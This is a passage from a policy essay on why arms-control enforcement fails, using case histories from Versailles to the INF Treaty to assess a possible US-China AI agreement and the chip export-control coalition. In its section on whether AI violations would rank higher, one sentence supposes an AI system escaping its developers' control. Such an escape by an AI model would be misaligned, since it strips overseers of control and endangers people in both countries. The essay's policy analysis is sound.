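In December 1924 the commission reported that Germany was still breaking the rules on its general staff, police, arms factories and military training. Ten months later, in the Locarno Pact, Germany promised to respect its western borders and the demilitarised zone along the Rhine. The British, French and German foreign ministers won the Nobel Peace Prize for the pact. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland in January 1926, and the control commissions closed a year later with most of the complaints unresolved.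 The League of Nations took over responsibility for inspections but never carried any out.

Better evidence would have helped little. A month before the commissions closed, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the violations to the German parliament. The Allies had known about most of them for years, though not about secret military work in the Soviet Union, and his speech changed nothing. Koch and colleagues blame "enforcement fatigue" and wishful thinking, which had affected even France by 1925.

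After the inspectors left, the arms company Krupp moved its secret design office back to its main works in Essen. In March 1935 Hitler renounced the military limits and announced an army of 500,000 men. Britain and France had already offered to replace the limits with equal ones. That June Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35% the size of Britain's, including submarines. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France would act only with Britain, and Britain called it a matter for the League. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that a military response would have succeeded quickly.

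The Allies had used the threat of occupation, not trade sanctions, and were easing Germany's reparations while its violations continued. So the German case is mostly about the loss of political will. Britain's weariness is also hard to separate from its belief that the treaty was unfair. Koch and colleagues think Britain was probably right that a long occupation would have destabilised Germany.

### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

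Sanctions played a larger role in Iraq. The Security Council cut off most of Iraq's trade in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. When the war ended in 1991, the Council decided to keep the ban in place until Iraq disarmed under UN inspection. Koch and colleagues cite figures from Hans Blix, who later headed the UN inspectors, that show Iraq's imports falling from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion a year over the next five years. In August and October 1991, all fifteen Council members voted for resolutions that demanded more from Iraq.

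The pressure on Iraq worked better than anyone outside the country knew. Saddam Hussein had secretly got rid of weapons, and by 1998 UN inspectors had destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles the Soviet Union had supplied.

The Council could not agree on what Iraq should get in return for disarming. The United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament before lifting any sanctions, while France and Russia wanted to reward progress in stages. Charles Duelfer, the American deputy head of the UN inspectorate, later called the resolution's vagueness on this point its "fatal flaw". Saddam complained as early as August 1991 that he had surrendered everything and received "not even a piece of bread", although he was still hiding a biological weapons programme.

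Trade also divided the Council's members. France wanted access to Iraqi oil and arms contracts. Russia hoped to resume weapons sales and recover the $7 billion to $9 billion Iraq owed it for past sales. Sanctions cost these two governments more than they cost Washington, and both felt less threatened by Iraq.

The United States then weakened Iraq's reason to comply. Blix observed that Iraq made concessions on inspections when it hoped a good report would end the sanctions. But in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. France and Russia were now paying for a policy whose aim was no longer the one the Council had approved.

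By then the sanctions were loosening. Ordinary Iraqis had suffered most from them, so in 1995 the Council created the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil through a UN account to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. Imports rose from $4.2 billion in 1997 to $13.7 billion in 2000. Much of this increase was legal, because oil prices rose and the Council raised and then abolished the limit on oil sales, although Koch and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of corruption.

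Corruption was also widespread. *Regime Strategic Intent*, key findings from the Iraq Survey Group's report on its post-war search, estimates that Iraq earned more than $11 billion illicitly between the early 1990s and 2003. About $2 billion of this came from kickbacks and surcharges linked to Oil-for-Food, and over $7.5 billion came from trade deals with other governments that bypassed the UN account. These deals did more to undermine the sanctions than the Oil-for-Food scandals, which got more attention.

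Saddam also gave foreigners rights to cheap Iraqi oil in exchange for help in ending the sanctions, the Arms Control Association reported. Iraqi documents named leading French and Russian politicians among the recipients, according to RFE/RL. These deals don't prove that Iraq bought any government's vote, since France and Russia had openly stated commercial reasons to want the sanctions lifted.

The inspections ended in December 1998. Iraq had restricted them again, and the United States and Britain responded with a 70-hour bombing campaign while the House of Representatives was impeaching President Clinton. The growing crisis in Kosovo soon required French and Russian help. Koch and colleagues think the bombing was counterproductive because the inspectors could not return for almost four years. When the Council voted to create a new inspectorate in December 1999, China, France, Russia and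 Malaysia abstained.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that by then Iraq was close to "a de facto end to the sanctions regime". The sanctions remained legally in force until May 2003 because the United States and Britain could veto any resolution that lifted them, but a veto could not make Iraq's neighbours comply.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Washington far less tolerant of Saddam, but he did not realise this until President Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, according to The Independent. That November the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance, and the inspectors returned as American troops gathered in the region. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer, then head of the Iraq Survey Group, told senators in 2004 that sanctions, isolation and the military build-up had forced Iraq to accept the inspectors, but that this pressure was "not sustainable"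 for long.

When the survey group reported that Iraq's weapons were largely gone, The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* quoted Jim Walsh, a Harvard security expert, as saying the inspections had worked as well as anyone could have wanted. The coalition had weakened even though its pressure had succeeded, and Iraq's secrecy had kept its members from seeing that success.

The survey group believed that Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. The years without inspectors, from 1998 to 2002, are a partial test of that view. Iraq sped up its missile work in those years and designed missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, far above the UN limit of 150, but did not put them into production. The group judged that Saddam did not restart his other banned programmes because doing so would have endangered his progress towards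 ending sanctions. Much of this rests on interviews with imprisoned officials who feared prosecution. If the group was right, even weak sanctions restrained Saddam while he hoped to escape them, and the greater danger would have come after they ended.

The Council had planned for that danger in 1991, when it approved long-term monitoring of Iraqi factories. But Iraq accepted monitoring mainly to get sanctions lifted, and Washington had made lifting them look unlikely. A clear schedule for lifting sanctions in stages, with monitoring continuing afterwards, might have kept the coalition together longer. It would have required the United States to accept that Saddam could stay in power.

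### The chip coalition

The nearest thing to a sanctions coalition in AI is the group of governments that restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022 but needed its allies' help. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Japanese companies make other essential tools and materials, and Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC.

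The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it and Japan began to require export licences for a wider range of equipment. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to a list of companies that its exporters need a licence to supply.

Companies in coalition countries have lost a lot of business. Nvidia said in April 2025 that a new licence requirement for a single chip, the H20, would cost it up to $5.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

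Chinese companies rushed to buy the older ASML machines they could still get, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024. The company expected that share to drop to about 20% in 2026. While sales to China were high, each new restriction discussed in The Hague would have cost the Netherlands more than in 2022.

The coalition's members also have different rules. The US has barred Americans from servicing equipment at China's most advanced chip plants since 2022, while Dutch and Japanese engineers could still do some of that work. In October 2025 a US House committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the world's five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee wanted the allies to close the gaps between their rules, as did American toolmakers, who had an obvious commercial interest. The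 Dutch government has insisted on making its own decisions, and in 2024 it took over the licensing of two older ASML models that the US had tried to control.

The United States has also loosened its own rules, most visibly in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 chip to China if the US government got a share of the revenue. That would be hard to explain for a Dutch minister who had asked ASML to give up sales for common security.

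China can also retaliate economically against coalition members. In August 2023 it began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use. In a related dispute in 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order less than two months after issuing it.

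Meanwhile China is learning to do without the coalition's products. In 2023 SMIC was making fairly advanced phone chips for Huawei on older ASML machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. If China succeeds, the controls will hold it back less and foreign suppliers will lose customers permanently.

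The coalition was still holding in November 2026, about four years after the first broad controls, but the Versailles commissions lasted longer than that before they closed. Companies in the coalition have no end date to wait for, and China has no list of conditions it could meet to have the controls lifted. Saddam thought for a few years that he might earn relief, whereas China has a strong reason to spend its money on substitutes instead.

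### Would a smaller coalition last longer?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, tries to restrict dual-use products that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. So an AI coalition would need fewer governments.

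A smaller coalition ought to last longer. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of staying in the coalition each year, and the coalition fails if any one leaves. A coalition of fifteen then has about a 2% chance of lasting five years, and a coalition of four has about a 36% chance. In practice, governments influence one another's decisions, and a large coalition can usually survive a few departures. But the chip coalition could not easily survive a Dutch or Taiwanese departure, because no other country could take over the work of ASML or TSMC.

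Small coalitions weaken too. Only Britain and France mattered in enforcing the Versailles limits on Germany, and the inspections lasted seven years. The two countries disagreed over how dangerous Germany was, and an AI coalition could have the same problem. If China broke the cap in the reference AI agreement, the United States might see a race for military superiority, while the Netherlands might see a dispute between two larger countries in which it lost its best customers. Taiwan would feel more threatened than either, but it would also be the easiest for China to hurt.

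Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give members a yearly benefit in return for what they gave up. Only countries whose AI rules an international agency had certified could import advanced chips, so a country that left would lose its supply. This would give most countries a strong reason to stay, but it matters less to the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose difficulty is lost sales. They might want the kind of compensation that Iraq's creditors never got, such as guaranteed orders from the other members. Belfield assumes that the best AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if it did not.

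If the reference agreement kept today's chip controls in place, the coalition would have little more to withhold when China cheated. If the agreement lifted them in return for the cap, Chinese companies could buy chips legally for years, and American and allied suppliers would come to depend on those sales again. A renewed ban would not affect the chips already in China, which would keep working for several years. The coalition would have to hold until those chips wore out or fell too far behind newer ones, while China could finish a forbidden training run in months.

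If the United States cheated, China would have no comparable coalition and would have to rely mainly on restricting its own exports, such as the rare earth metals it refines for most of the world. China would not have to keep allies on its side, but its exporters would lose sales each year, and its customers would start looking for other suppliers.

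## When do governments overlook violations for the sake of other goals?

Sometimes a government has the will and the means to punish a violation but holds back because it wants something else from the violator. Iklé doubted that governments would keep up sanctions at the expense of their other policies. Governments seldom admit this at the time, so the best evidence comes from documents they released decades later.

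If a coalition is tired, its enforcement should weaken with time, but a government that overlooks a violation for the sake of another goal should become stricter once it achieves that goal.

### Pakistan's bomb and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan never joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty by building a bomb. Its agents did break American export laws, and its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, broke a promise to Ronald Reagan.

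The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred American aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons. The Carter administration used it to suspend aid to Pakistan in 1979, after discovering an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route by which the United States armed the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the amendment until 1987.

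Reagan's officials knew that Pakistan's nuclear programme was continuing. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about it, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

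Congress passed two more laws in 1985. The Pressler Amendment barred aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The Solarz Amendment cut off aid to any country that illegally tried to buy American materials for such a device.

In July 1987 American authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and a very strong steel used in enrichment centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the argument that followed. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to cut aid to Pakistan unless it stopped its illegal purchases and accepted checks on its enrichment. The State Department warned against a "hasty reaction" because talks with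 Moscow about Afghanistan were at a critical stage.

In August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that Kahuta had apparently enriched uranium to more than 90%, which is weapons grade. Zia had promised Reagan to keep enrichment below 5%. He laughed off the charge and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December 1987. On the same day, Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device and argued that aid was the best way to dissuade it from getting one. The certification may have been literally true, since the law's test was whether Pakistan had a device, not whether it had the uranium for one. A month later, Reagan accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied but waived its penalty on security grounds.

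Because the Solarz Amendment had a waiver, Reagan could admit the violation and keep aid flowing. The Pressler Amendment had no waiver, which gave officials a strong reason to interpret its test as narrowly as they could. Harsh automatic penalties also give governments a reason to avoid imposing them. James Leach, a Republican congressman, complained that the Solarz Amendment put the government in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested a partial cut in aid.

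George H. W. Bush kept certifying that Pakistan had no bomb until October 1990, when he concluded that it had developed one, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Washington may have become stricter because it needed Pakistan less after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. But Pakistan's programme had also advanced, so the timing alone doesn't prove this.

Washington kept its supply route open until the Soviet army withdrew, which was a large gain. It is uncertain whether Pakistan would have closed the route, though in 1986 British and Australian diplomats thought it would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if American aid stopped. The harm came later, when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and A. Q. Khan, a founder of the network that Pervez had worked for, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

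### Iraq's gas attacks

The Reagan administration was just as well informed about Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran. By November 1983 American intelligence had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons "almost daily", according to declassified records in Battle (2003), *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein*. One memorandum that month also mentioned attacks on Kurdish rebels.

The State Department said the government had limited itself to "close monitoring" because it was officially neutral, had to protect its sources, and doubted that it could achieve much. Another department paper casts doubt on the last reason. It recorded that Iraq stopped using gas after an American protest that November and started again in February 1984. The pause may have had more to do with the fighting than the protest, but Washington had little basis for assuming that pressure was useless.

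That November, Reagan's directive on the war focused on the flow of oil and did not mention chemical weapons. In December his envoy, Donald Rumsfeld, did not raise them with Saddam Hussein, but he did tell the foreign minister that they were one of the things that made it difficult for the United States to help Iraq.

In March 1984 the United States publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas and stopped an American company from shipping it 22,000 pounds of a chemical for making weapons. When a reporter asked whether the finding would affect plans for closer relations with Iraq, the State Department's spokesman said no.

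Iran asked the UN to condemn Iraq by name. Washington told its delegate to seek a vote of "no decision" and to abstain if that failed, and Britain and France also wanted restraint. An Iraqi diplomat then told the State Department that his government preferred a Security Council statement to a resolution, and did not want the statement to name the offender. The Council issued such a statement on 30 March. The State Department noted in a memorandum that it contained all three elements the diplomat had wanted.

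The policy achieved its main purpose, since Iran did not win the war. By early 1988 the United States had become much more involved in the war. GBH (2013), an American public broadcaster, relayed a *Foreign Policy* report that Iraq had used mustard gas and sarin before four offensives that relied on American satellite images and maps.

A UN official warned in 1984 that Iran might make chemical weapons itself if nobody condemned Iraq for using them. Iran later acknowledged that it had developed the ability to make them during the war. In August 1990, two months before cutting off aid to Pakistan, the United States turned against Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait, not its use of chemical weapons.

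### Yeltsin and the Russian laboratories

The public record only partly supports a possible third case, in which Washington and London stopped pressing Russia about biological weapons in the 1990s to avoid weakening Boris Yeltsin.

In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit any of its non-military biological sites, and to negotiate access to its military ones. David Kelly, a British biologist who took part in all the visits, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). On visits before the agreement, officials had cited quarantine rules to keep the teams out of plague laboratories and had claimed that milling machines were for grinding salt. In 1993 and 1994 the teams found large production lines in hardened buildings, and space for filling weapons. Russia never let the teams into its military sites.

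In April 1994 American officials said of Russia that "there is still an offensive biological weapons program underway", according to Leitenberg (1996), *Biological Weapons Arms Control*. They thought Yeltsin's orders had not reached the people doing the work. Clinton raised the matter with him twice that year, and in May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open its military sites. A year later nobody had visited one. The last communication was a letter in April 1996 from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to his American counterpart, Warren Christopher, who did not answer it. Yeltsin was then two months away from an election against a Communist challenger.

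The United States was paying to destroy Russian missiles and other weapons, and Congress had forbidden the payments unless the president certified that Russia was committed to keeping its arms control agreements. Clinton certified this every year. Elisa Harris, who worked on the issue in his White House, told the Arms Control Association that all the relevant agencies judged Yeltsin's government to be committed. This suggests that the administration trusted Yeltsin, and perhaps that it wanted to continue the payments, but not that it chose to overlook violations for his sake.

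Kelly names several causes. Russia refused access and insisted on inspecting Western sites in return. The American drug company Pfizer resisted so strongly that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly also writes that the inspections competed with other problems in relations with Russia that were "more likely to be resolved". This is a weaker form of the same cause, since the Americans did not exactly trade the violation for anything but kept setting it aside for matters on which Russia might agree.

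The benefit of certifying became clearer in April 2002, when George W. Bush's administration declined to do so. The refusal hampered the programme for dismantling Russian weapons, Rissanen (2002) reports in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*. Refusing to certify did not open the military laboratories either.

### Chips in the trade talks

The American limits on chip sales to China are export policy, so relaxing them does not mean overlooking a violation. But the decisions made about them in 2025 and 2026 show what happens when a security measure becomes part of a trade negotiation.

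The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal on rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had restricted. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal for licences (Associated Press, *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, 2026).

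When Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 that December, he said he had informed Xi Jinping and that the government's share would be 25%, according to Fox Business' *Trump greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China, touts 25% US share*. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reported that the decision was partly meant to satisfy Beijing, which had been blocking imports of weaker chips. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) gave another reason, citing a person familiar with the discussions who said Trump saw little risk because Huawei already sold comparable systems. Both motives could have influenced the decision, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

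In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began to judge applications one by one. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, and independent testers in the United States had to check the chips (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

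Kessler's statement soon went out of date. In the quarter that began two weeks later, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. By then Beijing was limiting the trade more than Washington was. Washington had given up a security measure to gain goodwill from Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

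The same officials now handle trade and AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a leading trade negotiator, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng before the September 2026 summit. The Americans proposed the channel for AI incidents at that meeting, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026). After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had discussed both subjects and that he expected no change to the H200 policy. A week earlier he had blamed the Commerce Department for delaying controls on companies suspected of getting chips for China, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

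### Would an AI violation rank higher?

If China broke the cap in the reference AI agreement, an American president would have to weigh a response against its effects on tariffs, rare earth supplies, farm exports, Taiwan and the share prices of American chipmakers. The United States traded little with the Soviet Union, so pressing Moscow about the Krasnoyarsk radar cost American exporters almost nothing.

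Suppose that when a violation comes to light, each of a government's other goals has a 20% chance of being at too delicate a stage to risk a quarrel. With one such goal, the government is free to act 80% of the time. With five independent goals it is free 33% of the time, and with ten only 11%. Real goals overlap, and a determined president could override them, so the true figures may be higher. Close trade ties discourage penalties, but they also give each government more to withhold from the other as a penalty.

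One argument that AI could be different is that past enforcers did not expect violations to hurt their own people soon. Pakistan's bomb mainly threatened India, and Iraq's gas killed Iranians and Kurds. Russia's germ weapons could have reached Americans, but officials tended to see them as a leftover from the Soviet Union. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could endanger both countries at once. According to the War on the Rocks article, a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between them in the spring of 2026. They have since agreed to talk, warn each other of incidents and keep humans involved in major military actions, but they have not agreed to limit or inspect each other's AI development.

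Timing may matter as much as the size of the danger. In 1987 the Afghan talks were at a critical stage, while the harm from Pakistan's bomb seemed years away. A forbidden training run might finish in months, so its harm could come as soon as the next trade deadline. If American leaders thought the resulting model would give China military superiority, they would be unlikely to overlook the violation for the sake of farm exports.

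Governments might more easily ignore a late declaration, a training run slightly over the compute cap or a missing cluster of chips, especially just before a summit. Several such breaches could add up to a serious one without enforcement ever seeming worthwhile. When Reagan waived the Solarz penalty in January 1988, Pakistan had already far exceeded his 5% limit on enrichment. The White House said there were "crucial nonproliferation criteria which Pakistan continues to honor".

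## Why does the injured party so often respond by leaving the treaty?

A government that won't overlook a violation and can't punish the violator can still stop honoring the treaty, because that requires no other government's vote or help. The United States did this in 2019, when it left the INF Treaty after five years of accusing Russia of violating it.

States have left several other arms control agreements since 2002, and not always because another party cheated. *Hard Times for Arms Control* (Miller, 2022) lists the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty forbade, and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which Russia stopped observing in 2007. Donald Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its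 limits. Iran then began to exceed them in stages. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined the ban.

Miller thinks these early endings make the next agreement harder to reach, because governments see less reason to spend years negotiating limits that may not last.

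### The right to leave

Most modern arms control treaties copy a formula from the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A party may leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other parties can call its reasons false or trivial, but they can't block its withdrawal. The last two treaties in the table don't require any reasons. Japan used the naval treaty's withdrawal clause in 1934, and the limits on its warships lapsed two years later. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads requires only written notice, according to the text printed by Outlook India.

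| Treaty | Notice | Stated grounds | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Departing state, which must explain itself to the other parties and the Security Council |
| BWC (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | As for the NPT |
| CWC (1993) | 90 days | Extraordinary events | As for the NPT |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | Departing state, which must explain itself to the other party |
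| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | As for the ABM Treaty |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | As for the ABM Treaty |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None | Nobody |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 3 months | None | Nobody |

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave only when all the others consent, when the parties meant to permit withdrawal, or when the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but the test is strict.

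Suspending a treaty is a milder step than leaving it, because a state can later resume its obligations without a new ratification, which in the United States requires two-thirds of the Senate. Article 60 permits suspension after a material breach, but some governments have also claimed the right to suspend without a clear legal basis. The landmine ban does not let a country leave during a war, so in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

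### The 9M729

The INF Treaty removed more than 2,600 American and Soviet missiles. Its inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last of those missiles was gone. Koch and colleagues note that the negotiators thought ten years would be enough, but it was not.

The fullest official account of what Russia did next is a November 2018 press statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had probably begun secret work on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. The treaty let a party test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly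 a forbidden distance from a launcher that was easy to hide.

*Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service study, cites press reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008 and began to tell members of Congress in late 2011. The officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 they publicly declared that Russia had violated the treaty, without naming the missile or citing evidence. Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin, and delegations from the two countries met that September.

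Russia denied everything and asked for more information, which Coats took as an attempt to learn how the Americans had found out. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty, in part by installing Mk-41 launchers, which ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, at a missile defence base in Romania. The Congressional Research Service thought the treaty's definitions did not cover a launcher that had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile, but added that Washington might still be wise to take extra steps to reassure Moscow.

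The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, had not met since 2000. The United States convened it in November 2016 and again in December 2017, but neither meeting resolved the dispute. In between, Russia apparently began to deploy the missile. When the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range.

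On 8 December 2017, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's signing, the Trump administration announced a plan to bring Russia back into compliance. The administration would keep talking to Russia, take economic measures against those who had developed and built the missile, and start research on an American missile of the same class, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested the result. The economic measures and the research would end if Russia complied.

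The plan had a precedent. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate, and the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own missiles only after the first American ones arrived in 1983. But in 2018 no European government had offered to host new missiles. The United States had also weakened its own position. In 2015 a Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, told Congress that some of the military investments would go ahead "irrespective of Russia's decisions", and the Congressional Research Service noted that this could remove Russia's incentive to comply.

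The plan lasted ten months, until Trump said on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The announcement surprised many observers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. Trump blamed Russia's violation and China, which had never joined the treaty and was building up its missiles of this range. In December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply.

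At a meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers, because looking at a missile would not tell them how far it could fly. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It could still have revoked the notice, and an opinion piece giving the American case in The Moscow Times (2019) said that Washington would consider revoking it if Russia complied. Russia suspended the treaty as well, and it ended on 2 August.

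### Was leaving a punishment?

Staying in the treaty would have held the United States to a limit that Russia ignored. Two months before Trump gave notice of withdrawal, the National Institute for Public Policy (2018), which published Koch and colleagues' study, argued for doing so, partly because tolerating the violation would further erode the credibility of arms control agreements. But Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, had warned Congress that Russia might welcome an American exit, and that it would be a mistake to respond in a way that Moscow would see "as a reward rather than as a punishment".

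A government might leave anyway because it can do better outside the treaty than as the only side obeying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty is worth 10 units to each side when both keep it. If one cheats and the other stays, the cheater gets 15 and the honest side gets 2. If the honest side leaves and both are free to build, it gets 5, which is 3 more than it gets by staying, whatever happens to the cheater.

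The effect of exit on the cheater depends on how much it values open competition. If open competition is also worth 5 to the cheater, it loses 10 units when the other side leaves and ends up worse off than if it had never cheated. If open competition is instead worth 12 to the cheater, perhaps because it has other neighbours to aim at, it loses only 3 units and is still 2 units better off than when both sides kept the treaty. Exit punishes only a violator that prefers having the treaty to having none. For any other violator, it is at most restorative, in Iklé's term.

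There is evidence for both readings of Russia. It could have used the withdrawal clause, for example by citing China's missiles, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it may have hoped the United States would leave first and free it from the treaty. Coats believed that Russia wanted to escape the treaty's limits while the United States kept observing them, which is the 15 in the example. After the exit, Putin announced that Russia would not deploy missiles of this range in any region until American ones arrived there, and invited Washington to do the same. He may have valued a limit on American missiles in Europe, and he may also have wanted to freeze a Russian lead, since Russia had reportedly deployed four battalions of the 9M729 by then. NATO rejected the offer because of that lead.

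Leaving the INF Treaty also freed the United States to deploy missiles that the treaty had banned. Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that the US Army has since sent Typhon, a mobile launcher that can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines and Australia, and that Germany has asked to buy some. Typhon uses a version of the Mk-41, the launcher at the Romanian base that Russia had complained about. This makes it less likely that Russia simply invented its concern, though it does not prove that the base broke the treaty.

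Russia cited these deployments when it dropped its moratorium on 4 August 2025. A senior Ukrainian official said that Russia began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine later that month and had fired it 23 times by the end of October, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source said that one flew more than 1,200 kilometres, and Reuters saw photographs of debris marked with the missile's name. If that distance is correct, so was the American accusation of 2014, but the treaty had ended six years earlier.

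### North Korea leaves twice

A violator can use the same clause to escape. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, where it expected to find waste showing how much plutonium the country had made. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, complaining of American military exercises with South Korea and of bias at the IAEA.

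After North Korea gave its three months' notice, the Security Council asked it to reconsider, with China abstaining, and the United States opened direct talks, which North Korea had not obtained in its years as a treaty member. On 11 June, the day before the notice would have run out, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal. Further talks led to the 1994 freeze on its plutonium production, in exchange for which it was promised fuel oil and two power reactors.

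The deal broke down at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty has no provision for pausing the notice period. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, and on an ordinary reading a state that has done so must begin a new notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

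Many governments, including that of the United States, still do not accept that North Korea left the NPT lawfully. At the next NPT meeting, in 2003, the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself so that the members would not have to decide. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council adopted no resolution on it until North Korea tested missiles in July 2006. In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT. That principle makes the legal status of North Korea's exit less important, but someone still has to enforce it.

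### Keeping half a treaty

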